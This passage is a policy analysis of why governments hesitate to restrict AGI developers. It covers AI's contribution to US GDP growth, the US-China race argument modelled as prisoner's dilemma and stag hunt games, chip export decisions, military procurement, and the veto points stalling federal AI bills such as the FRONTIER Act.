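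Politicians often quote AI's share of economic growth, and the published figures range from 12% to 92%. The figures differ mostly in what they count and whether they subtract imports.

Suppose an American company spends $100 million on servers, $80 million of which pays for chips and parts made in Taiwan. Statisticians record $100 million of investment and subtract $80 million of imports, so the purchase adds $20 million to American GDP. GDP measures what a country produces, so the subtraction removes the Taiwanese production that the investment figure included. It doesn't mean that the imports make the country poorer.

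Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) estimated AI's contribution to GDP growth for the Federal Reserve Board in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusted for trade in computers and parts. They warn that the result is approximate, because the national accounts have no line for AI and some of this spending is unrelated to it. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their figures for two quarters. In late 2025, the spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth before the trade adjustment and only 0.14 after it. In early 2026, it added 0.73 points after the adjustment, out of total growth of 2.1%.

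In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026), James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compared several ways to measure that contribution. The broadest counts all "information processing" equipment, which includes medical instruments and photocopiers. His preferred measure counts only computers, software and data centres, and subtracts imports.

| Period | Estimate | What it counts | Share of US growth |
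| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | Jason Furman of Harvard, cited by Knightley | Technology and software investment | 92% |
| First nine months of 2025 | Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics, cited by Fortune | AI-related sectors | 12% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues, cited by Axios | AI-related investment, before imports | About 56% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Same | AI-related investment, after imports | About 35% |
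| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Knightley | Broadest measure, before imports | 50% |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Same | Preferred measure, after imports | 36% |

Patro and Rubinton (2026), economists at the St. Louis Fed, also studied the first nine months of 2025. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, they concluded that AI-related investment had "contributed significantly" to GDP growth. According to Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, they counted information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction. These categories are broad, so their result is probably closer to an upper limit than to a measure of AI alone.

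AI investment's share of economic growth can mislead even when it is measured accurately, because a small contribution makes up a large share when growth is slow. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was only 0.2%, according to the revised figures in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. A contribution of 0.14 percentage points from AI investment would be 70% of that.

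These sums also don't show what would have happened without the AI boom. Knightley finds that other business investment fell year over year for six straight quarters, and thinks technology spending displaced it. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4% annual rate, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes this to data centres displacing home building. If AI companies spent less, some of the builders and credit they use would probably go back into housing.

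About a third of growth is still a very large share for one technology, and presidents like to take credit for growth. When the first estimate for that quarter came out, Trump told reporters on the way to a campaign rally that the country was "doing unbelievably well".

### Whether a limit would cause a recession

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for about half of economic growth. According to Asianet Newsable, he warned that a reversal would risk a recession and said, "We can't afford to go backwards". He denied that he was asking for a bailout. In May 2026, after leaving the White House, he wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Fortune (2026) reports that he put AI's share of first-quarter growth at 75%, more than twice the share that Soto and colleagues' figures imply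 once imports are subtracted.

AI also supports the economy through share prices. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. They depend on AI to different degrees, but investors' hopes for AI had raised most of their share prices. When share prices rise, shareholders feel richer and spend more. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, uses a standard estimate that consumers cut spending by about 2 cents for each dollar they lose in shares. By that estimate, a $10 trillion fall would reduce spending by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thinks this probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession.

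These figures suggest Sacks was right that a full reversal would risk a recession. AI investment contributes 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth. If that investment stopped growing, growth would fall to about 1.4%. If it shrank as fast as it had been rising, growth would fall to about 0.6%, and a $10 trillion fall in share prices would eliminate the remaining growth. This rough estimate leaves out the reduced spending of people who lose their jobs.

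But a limit on training more powerful models would not fully reverse AI investment, because companies could keep building data centres to serve customers with existing models, though investors might finance fewer of them. Much of the lost spending would have gone to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so those countries would share the damage. A politician who quotes AI's contribution to growth without subtracting imports will therefore overestimate what a limit would cost the United States. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which left it more room to slow than it had when Sacks gave his warning.

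The gains from AI shares are also concentrated. Knightley reports that the top fifth of American households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth and the bottom 60% hold 15%. Many voters would hardly notice a fall in share prices unless they lost their jobs as a result. This may be one reason communities have voted against data centres despite the tax revenue, and Texas's governor turned against an industry he had promised to attract. Voter anger can outweigh the political risk of restricting an industry the economy depends on.

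### Britain and the European Union

If dependence on AGI companies stops governments from restricting them, governments without such companies should find it easier to impose restrictions. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain but is owned by an American company, and no leading AGI developer is based in the EU.

Britain does not fit this prediction well. In January 2025 its government accepted nearly all the recommendations of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for it. The plan called for zones where data centres would get power and planning permission faster, and for twenty times as much public computing capacity by 2030. It also recommended that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI produce economic growth. Meanwhile, the government did not introduce its promised bill on the most powerful models. Ministers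 worried about slow growth may not want to discourage companies they hope to attract, so a country can hold back from restricting AI companies before it has much of an industry to lose.

The EU fits this explanation better. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date was August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also wanted to reduce the burden on European business after Mario Draghi, in his 2024 report on competitiveness, blamed regulation for holding back the continent's technology companies.

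The Commission delayed the high-risk rules but not the existing duties on the most capable general-purpose models. The high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies that make or use AI, while those duties fall mainly on American developers, so the EU gave relief where its own industry would benefit most. The missing standards may be enough to explain the delay, but the pattern is also what we would expect if governments are more willing to restrict other countries' companies than their own.

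### Why governments restrict other industries they promote

Governments have long subsidised aircraft makers, paid for medical research and rescued banks, and they regulate all three industries strictly. In March 2019 the United States grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes had killed 346 people. Boeing was one of the country's largest exporters, and in January 2020 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury secretary, said its troubles might take half a percentage point off that year's growth. So a government can accept a loss about as large as AI investment's contribution to growth in the more careful estimates above, when the danger is plain enough. Even so, the American regulator acted later than those in China and Europe.

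AI differs from these industries in at least three ways, apart from how visible the harm is. One is that AI companies' customers bear no more of the risk from AGI than anyone else. Passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe, so strict inspection helps airlines sell tickets. A company that uses an AI model for its accounts is in no more danger from AGI than a company that doesn't, so a licence to train models would do little to help an AI company win customers.

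The United States has certified aircraft since the 1920s and has required drug makers to show that new medicines are safe since 1938, so investors in Boeing or Pfizer bought shares in companies that already needed approval for their products. AI companies, by contrast, attracted hundreds of billions of dollars without needing permission to train a model. A licence introduced now would impose a loss that their investors had not expected.

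AI companies' share prices depend heavily on models that don't exist yet. Boeing could repair the 737 MAX and resume selling it, but a cap on capability would take away part of the growth that investors have paid for. A licence with clear conditions would hurt share prices much less than a cap, because companies that met them could still build more powerful models.

### What happens when share prices fall

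Falling share prices could make restriction either more or less likely. A smaller industry has less to lose from restriction and less money to fight it. But a government that fears a recession may avoid anything that could frighten investors further.

The sell-off of autumn 2026 was a first test of this explanation. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Two weeks after the November drop, Trump was still telling foreign leaders that he opposed anything that would stifle AI. He also pressed for Jensen Huang's return as head of Nvidia, which he called critical to the economy, according to Mint. In December the White House set deadlines for AI companies' voluntary promises but did not propose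 binding limits.

So the administration became, if anything, more protective. This is weak evidence, because only a few weeks had passed and the latest growth figures were still strong. The prospect of restrictions may also have caused some of the fall. Reuters reported that investors were worried, among other things, that the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres.

After earlier crashes, Congress tightened the rules it blamed for the losses. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on accounting in 2002, after the dot-com crash and the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking in 2010, after the financial crisis. If AI shares collapsed, we would expect new rules on how AI companies borrow and report their profits before any limit on what they may train. A long slump would also leave them less money for training, so legislators might see less need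 for a limit.

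## Rivalry between states

President Trump usually cites economic growth and competition with China as his reasons for refusing to limit AI. Garekar quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" in September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slower pace. This is the race argument, which holds that a country that restrains its own AI developers will lose a decisive lead to a rival. An official could accept it even if she believed the companies' warnings, had a workable bill and owed the industry nothing.

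### Four premises

The race argument needs all four of these claims:

1. The first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. The rival is close behind and will not stop.
3. Restraint at home would slow the home country more than the rival.
4. Losing would be worse than the extra risk that comes from going fast.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, strongly believes the first premise. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The best support for this premise would be AI that sped up AI research so much that a lead of months grew into years. The premise would look weak if followers kept catching up within months. A lead in a powerful weapon isn't always decisive. The United States alone had nuclear weapons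 from 1945 to 1949, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

China's open-weight models are nearly as powerful as American ones and far cheaper to use, The Straits Times reports. But Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is harder to know whether China would pause. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," Bessent said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The United States could test this claim by offering China a pause with inspections, but as far as the public record shows, it has never done so. If China refused, or agreed and then cheated, the claim would be much more credible.

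The third premise is that an American slowdown would not slow China, because American law doesn't bind Chinese laboratories. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, however, an American slowdown would slow China too. On 8 September American security agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of extracting billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a House committee that Chinese developers "distill from the US models", and that he called "distill" a polite word for stealing. Limits on releases might even widen the American lead, because Chinese companies can't query a model that nobody outside its developer can use. Evidence that Chinese models kept improving at the same rate through a long gap in American releases would support the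 premise.

The fourth premise compares two bad outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restriction makes a Chinese victory 20 percentage points more likely and a disaster 5 points less likely. It is then worthwhile only if the disaster would be more than four times as bad as the victory. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He also told the committee that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have AI. That is true if the AI obeys its owner, but if nobody can control it, it matters much less who built it. Not all national security specialists accept the premise. In a 2026 survey, about three in ten put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for AI leadership.

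Even if all four premises are true, they are a poor reason to oppose confidential reports on training runs, because reporting would hardly slow anyone down. An official who fears that China will steal American models should want to know more about which models the companies have and how well they guard them.

### Two games

Suppose the United States and China can each choose to race or to restrain their developers. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how much the American government values the outcome, and the second is how much the Chinese government does. The numbers are invented.

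| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Rivalry between states is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one between AI laboratories. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 2. If neither raced, each would get 3.

The table leaves out the danger that both countries share. Suppose that if either country races, there is a 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. Every payoff except those for mutual restraint then falls by 40%.

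| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| United States races | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

Now the United States would rather hold back if China does, because 3 is more than 2.4, but it still does better by racing if China races. Each country prefers mutual restraint but needs assurance that the other will hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare.

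With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the risk of disaster passes 25%, because a 75% chance of getting 4 is worth 3. If disaster counts as −96 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 1%. If two racers create much more danger than one, restraint can become the better choice whatever the rival does. With disaster counted as 0, this happens if the risk is 40% with one racer and more than 70% with two.

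If the risk of disaster is 40%, the United States should hold back when it thinks China is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the risk is 30%, that threshold is about 78%. Fear of losing makes cooperation harder. If holding back alone is as bad as the disaster, as Bessent's remarks suggest, the threshold at a 40% risk rises from 50% to 67%.

Mutual restraint also requires both governments to believe in the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 40% but Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing expects a payoff of 3.8 from racing alone and will race whatever Washington does. Washington's best reply is then to race as well. The country that is behind also has reason to refuse a freeze, which would keep it in second place. If mutual restraint were worth only 2.5 to China, it would prefer restraint to racing alone only if it put the risk above 37.5%.

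Verification, which lets each country check what the other is doing, helps in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a probability v of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to resume racing, which gives both 2. Cheating then yields 4 − 2v on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual compliance if v is above 50%. In the stag hunt, neither country wants to cheat while the other complies, so inspections are needed mainly to reassure each country that the other is complying.

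Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, partly because compliance is harder to verify and civilian and military uses are inseparable. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes cooperate by threatening to retaliate, but Dasdan notes that this requires them to be patient, to expect their dealings to continue indefinitely, and to see each other's moves. A government that expects AGI to bring a final victory doesn't expect those dealings to continue for long, so the threat of retaliation may not deter it.

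As evidence, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons. But a faulty drone doesn't endanger both armies at once, so the war is weak evidence of how rivals behave when they share a danger. Dasdan also calls verification of AI impossible. That is too strong for today's largest training runs, because inspectors could look for the big clusters of chips that Barnett describes.

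### Three summits on AI

The American government officially opposes international control of AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, urged other countries to reject global governance. He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He offered those countries American AI technology and help paying for it.

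Trump has still discussed AI with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at three summits in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before they met in Washington on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi told him at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

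CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early October he was still rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

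Trump's position softened after he met Xi in Shenzhen in November. On 19 November he was still attacking "globalist regulation", but the next day he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what these would be or when they would start. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the talks included this.

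If fear of China were Trump's only objection to limits, he should have welcomed limits that also bound China, but in September he didn't. This makes sense if he also thought the danger was a hoax, because he would then have nothing to gain from mutual restraint while he believed he was ahead. The November announcement fits the race argument better, since he proposed guardrails for both countries but still no binding ones for American companies alone. But the announcement had no details and so committed him to little, and he made it when voters had just punished his party and AI had become an election issue.

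The incident channel could lead to new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The US federal government has no such general requirement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that the two countries could agree on much more than they had in September. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

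### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chinese officials say they want to develop AI and govern it jointly with other countries. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Xi repeated in Shenzhen that China and the United States should work together against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent says China is willing to talk because the United States is ahead, as Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026) reports. He may be right, since a country that is behind gains if the leader slows down. But a self-interested offer can still be worth accepting, provided inspectors can check whether China complies.

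The evidence that China's government has made AGI itself a priority is mixed. The Politburo endorsed its development in 2023, and Chinese companies are trying to build it. The American agencies said the copying of American models had potentially happened "with Chinese government awareness". However, the main targets in the national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for how widely people and businesses use AI, with adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

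China's chip orders also suggest that its government is not sprinting to build AGI. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them buy, because China is trying to develop its own. A government that expected AGI to be decisive within a few years would probably want the best chips immediately. But it might also refuse to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off, so this is only moderate evidence.

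A Chinese or American company could build AGI without a state AGI programme. Each country's precautions can look like aggression to the other. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, of a Chinese think tank, said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason China is so committed to AI leadership. Neither the commission nor Gao sets policy, but officials in each country can quote the other side's statement as proof that their rival will not stop.

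### Selling chips to the rival

The American government allows sales of advanced chips to China, which is odd if fear of China drives its policy. Bessent told the House committee that keeping such chips from other countries was "very important", but the administration had already agreed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. These included 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

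If Tencent's chips were all H200s and each performed 4×10^14 useful operations per second, Tencent could complete a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But officials didn't know the sales would stall when they approved them, so the approvals are still evidence of what they were willing to risk.

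Trump defends the sales by saying that China makes chips too, and "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Selling to China might keep its developers dependent on American suppliers and leave its own chipmakers with fewer customers. This argument is serious, but it doesn't fit well with Bessent's view that China is many years behind. If he is right, American sales would give China chips that it could not match for years. Chinese buyers have also placed few orders, which suggests that the offer has not created much dependence.

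The government has since become stricter. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Four days later Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. The leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The change followed reports that American intelligence suspected a woman close to Huang of working for China, so political embarrassment may partly explain it.

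Officials weigh the rivalry differently. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured chip sales, while Bessent has been more hawkish, and KJZZ reports that Trump has acknowledged both views. For Bessent and some members of Congress, fear of losing to China may well be the main reason not to restrict AI companies. For Trump it seems to be one reason among several. If he could accept a smaller lead in return for Nvidia's sales, he could presumably accept one for safety, unless he thinks the danger is small.

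### The armed forces as customers

Rivalry also makes the government a customer of the companies it might restrict. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. In a later memorandum, the president told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly, from several suppliers, and to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on.

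A general who relies on a model has good reason to oppose a law that would let another agency withdraw it. She may want the next model as soon as possible, particularly if she expects the Chinese army to have something similar. But legislators can exempt the armed forces and still restrict what companies sell to everyone else, as the EU did in its AI Act. It is harder to limit training without affecting the armed forces, because they buy versions of the same models that companies develop for the public.

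Militaries also need AI they can control. The memorandum calls for "robust, steerable, controllable" systems, so a commander who believed that the next model might escape control would have a military reason to delay it. The rule against disabling systems also shows that the US government will impose terms on AI companies when it fears for its own operations.

### Countries outside the race

If rivalry prevents governments from restricting AI companies, countries with no chance of winning should restrict them more than the United States and China do. After the Beijing summit, Trump said that Xi saw AI as a contest between their two countries, and that the others were "way behind", according to News' *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (2026). As with the explanation based on economic dependence on AI, the EU fits the prediction fairly well and Britain doesn't. Most other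 countries have no power over frontier models comparable to the EU's.

One reply is that a small country's ban would mostly move development elsewhere. Suppose a country hosts 2% of the world's frontier AI development, and a ban moves nine-tenths of that work abroad. Worldwide development then falls by 0.2%. If the risk of disaster was 10% and falls in proportion, the ban reduces it by only 0.02 percentage points, and the country loses the jobs. A ban in a country with no frontier developer would reduce the risk even less.

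Rivalry between states is a good reason for a country not to ban AGI programmes on its own, but a weaker reason not to regulate sales. A company can move its researchers to another country, but not its customers. The EU can fine American developers even though they train their models outside the EU. A small country has less influence because a developer might leave its market, but several small countries could adopt the same rule.

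The rivalry also affects most of these countries. The United States offers them its technology while asking them to reject global governance, and China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that restricts American models might lose access to the next one or annoy an ally that protects it.

A few smaller countries could slow AI development well beyond their own borders. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could in principle slow AI development in both the United States and China. The Dutch government already restricts exports of these machines to China, partly at the urging of the US government. It has not used the same power to slow development in the United States. Doing so would hurt one of the Netherlands' most valuable companies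 and anger its most important ally.

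## Slow legislatures, split authority and unused powers

An official who believes the warnings, rejects the race argument and wants to restrict AGI companies may still fail because too many other people have to agree. A federal licensing law in the United States would need approval from committees, both chambers of Congress and normally the president. If the number of required approvals is the main reason governments have not restricted these companies, popular bills should stall, countries that require fewer approvals should restrict the companies more, and officials should fully use the powers they already hold.

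### Why bills that most legislators like can fail

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as any person or body that must agree before policy can change. A veto point is a stage at which one of them can stop a bill. Each veto player accepts only laws it prefers to the existing law, so adding another can shrink the set of laws that can pass but never enlarge it.

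Suppose we rate AI laws from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a total ban), that current federal law is at 1, and that everyone prefers whichever law is closer to their own ideal. A House whose ideal is 6 would accept anything stricter than the current law. A Senate at 4 would accept anything up to 7, but a president at 1.5 would accept nothing above 2. Only new laws between 1 and 2 could pass, although both chambers want much stricter ones. Adding a committee at 5 would make no difference, because it would accept everything the president accepts. One veto player with unusual views can therefore matter more than several who roughly agree.

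Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing each of six stages: a House committee, the House floor, a Senate committee, the Senate floor, agreement on a single text, and the president's signature. If the stages were independent, it would have a 4.7% chance of becoming law. But the same events and voters influence the people at every stage, so the outcomes are correlated. Suppose instead that half the time the political mood is good and the bill has a 90% chance at each stage, and half the time the mood is bad and it has a 30% chance. The average at each stage is still 60%, but the bill now has a 27% chance of becoming law. Having many veto points is therefore less of a barrier if a single event can change minds at every stage.

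Two rules of Congress make a delayed bill more likely to fail. Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and any bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have stopped states, for three years, from regulating how companies build AI models.

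The draft faced a White House that was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Two Republicans and two other Democrats supported the draft, but the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

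As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees because it also covered subjects such as cybersecurity and teacher training. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters split the legislation into 11 bills so that each committee would handle only its own subject. The Science Committee approved its share over the summer. By 17 September none of the bills had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

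The rules for frontier models went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. They had turned the draft into a bill in seven weeks, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly calls fast for Congress. But in mid-September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace, the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterms. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Saxena reports that 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the break and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

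Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Crowell & Moring report that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, but no floor vote is known to have followed. Trahan rewrote the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. This change won over safety groups but may have lost the support of Obernolte, the bill's most important Republican. As of early December, he had not signed on to the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

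### What the pending bills would let a government stop

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared Trahan's revised bill with two others on 4 December. One was the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had just introduced. The other was the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House had published as a discussion draft. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from September, goes further than all three.

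| Bill | Strongest power | When the power applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Blocking dangerous models | In the July version, during development, internal use or release, but only in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Refusing a licence | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Limiting how fast a model's capabilities grow, or what goes into developing it | During development and before internal use or release |
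| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development | Before and during training |

The July text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the government intervene further inside companies than any existing American law does. If the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk", he could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. A first order would last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it as often as he found that the danger remained.

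But the power would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer. The July text lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, which is backwards because the technology needs less computing power each year. Officials could also use the power only if an emergency was under way or close, not merely because a company was making fast progress towards AGI.

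The SAFE AI Act would address that progress directly. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set limits on the growth of capabilities and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could, in effect, ban fully automated AI research. The bill would also put government evaluators inside the companies. But most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If the president signed it on 1 July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, ten months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

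Sanders and Casar propose pausing development of models that use at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written its safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies would then need authorisation to develop such models, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

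Companies may now keep training while Congress argues, but under Sanders and Casar's pause they would have to wait while the Senate argued over who should run the department. By contrast, a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release but let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency is slow or understaffed, that default could matter more than the standard it is supposed to apply.

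### How preemption split the supporters of regulation

Preemption means that federal law overrides state laws. Developers like it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Some Democrats also favor uniform rules. Scott Peters of California, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, praised its uniform standards in a statement published by Obernolte's office. But the state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier developers, so many safety advocates don't want to give them up for a federal law that might be weaker.

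Suppose 45 senators want federal AI rules without preemption of state laws, but 20 of them would vote against any bill that included it. Another 30 would support federal rules only with preemption, and 25 oppose any rules. A bill without preemption gets 45 votes and a bill with it gets 55. Neither reaches 60, although 75 senators want a federal law.

Attempts to preempt state AI laws without setting federal rules have fared much worse. The measure that the Senate rejected by 99 to 1 in July 2025 would have frozen state AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. Republican leaders tried again later that year and failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" state laws and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,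 Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that governors of both parties objected. Florida's Ron DeSantis, a Republican, said "an executive order can't block states".

He was right that the order could not cancel a state law by itself, and the agencies were slow to carry it out. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), the Commerce Department was late with its review of state laws, so the Federal Communications Commission could not start work on a national disclosure standard. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with its part. The Justice Department, however, joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado's AI law. Split authority has therefore also slowed the administration's efforts to remove rules.

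In 2026 the debate shifted to whether federal rules would justify preempting state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption provision made it harmful overall. The sponsors narrowed that provision before introducing the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Saxena reports that Trahan's office still expected the bill to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

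The Senate faced the same trade in September, when negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further.

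Those groups may have been wise to hold out. By December, none of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would override stronger state laws. But no federal rules had passed, and Republicans who see preemption as the main reason to vote for a bill now have less reason to vote for one. State laws may still help supporters of regulation in Congress. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants mandatory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful about a federal law partly because the states had been pressuring Congress.

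### The export controls of June 2026

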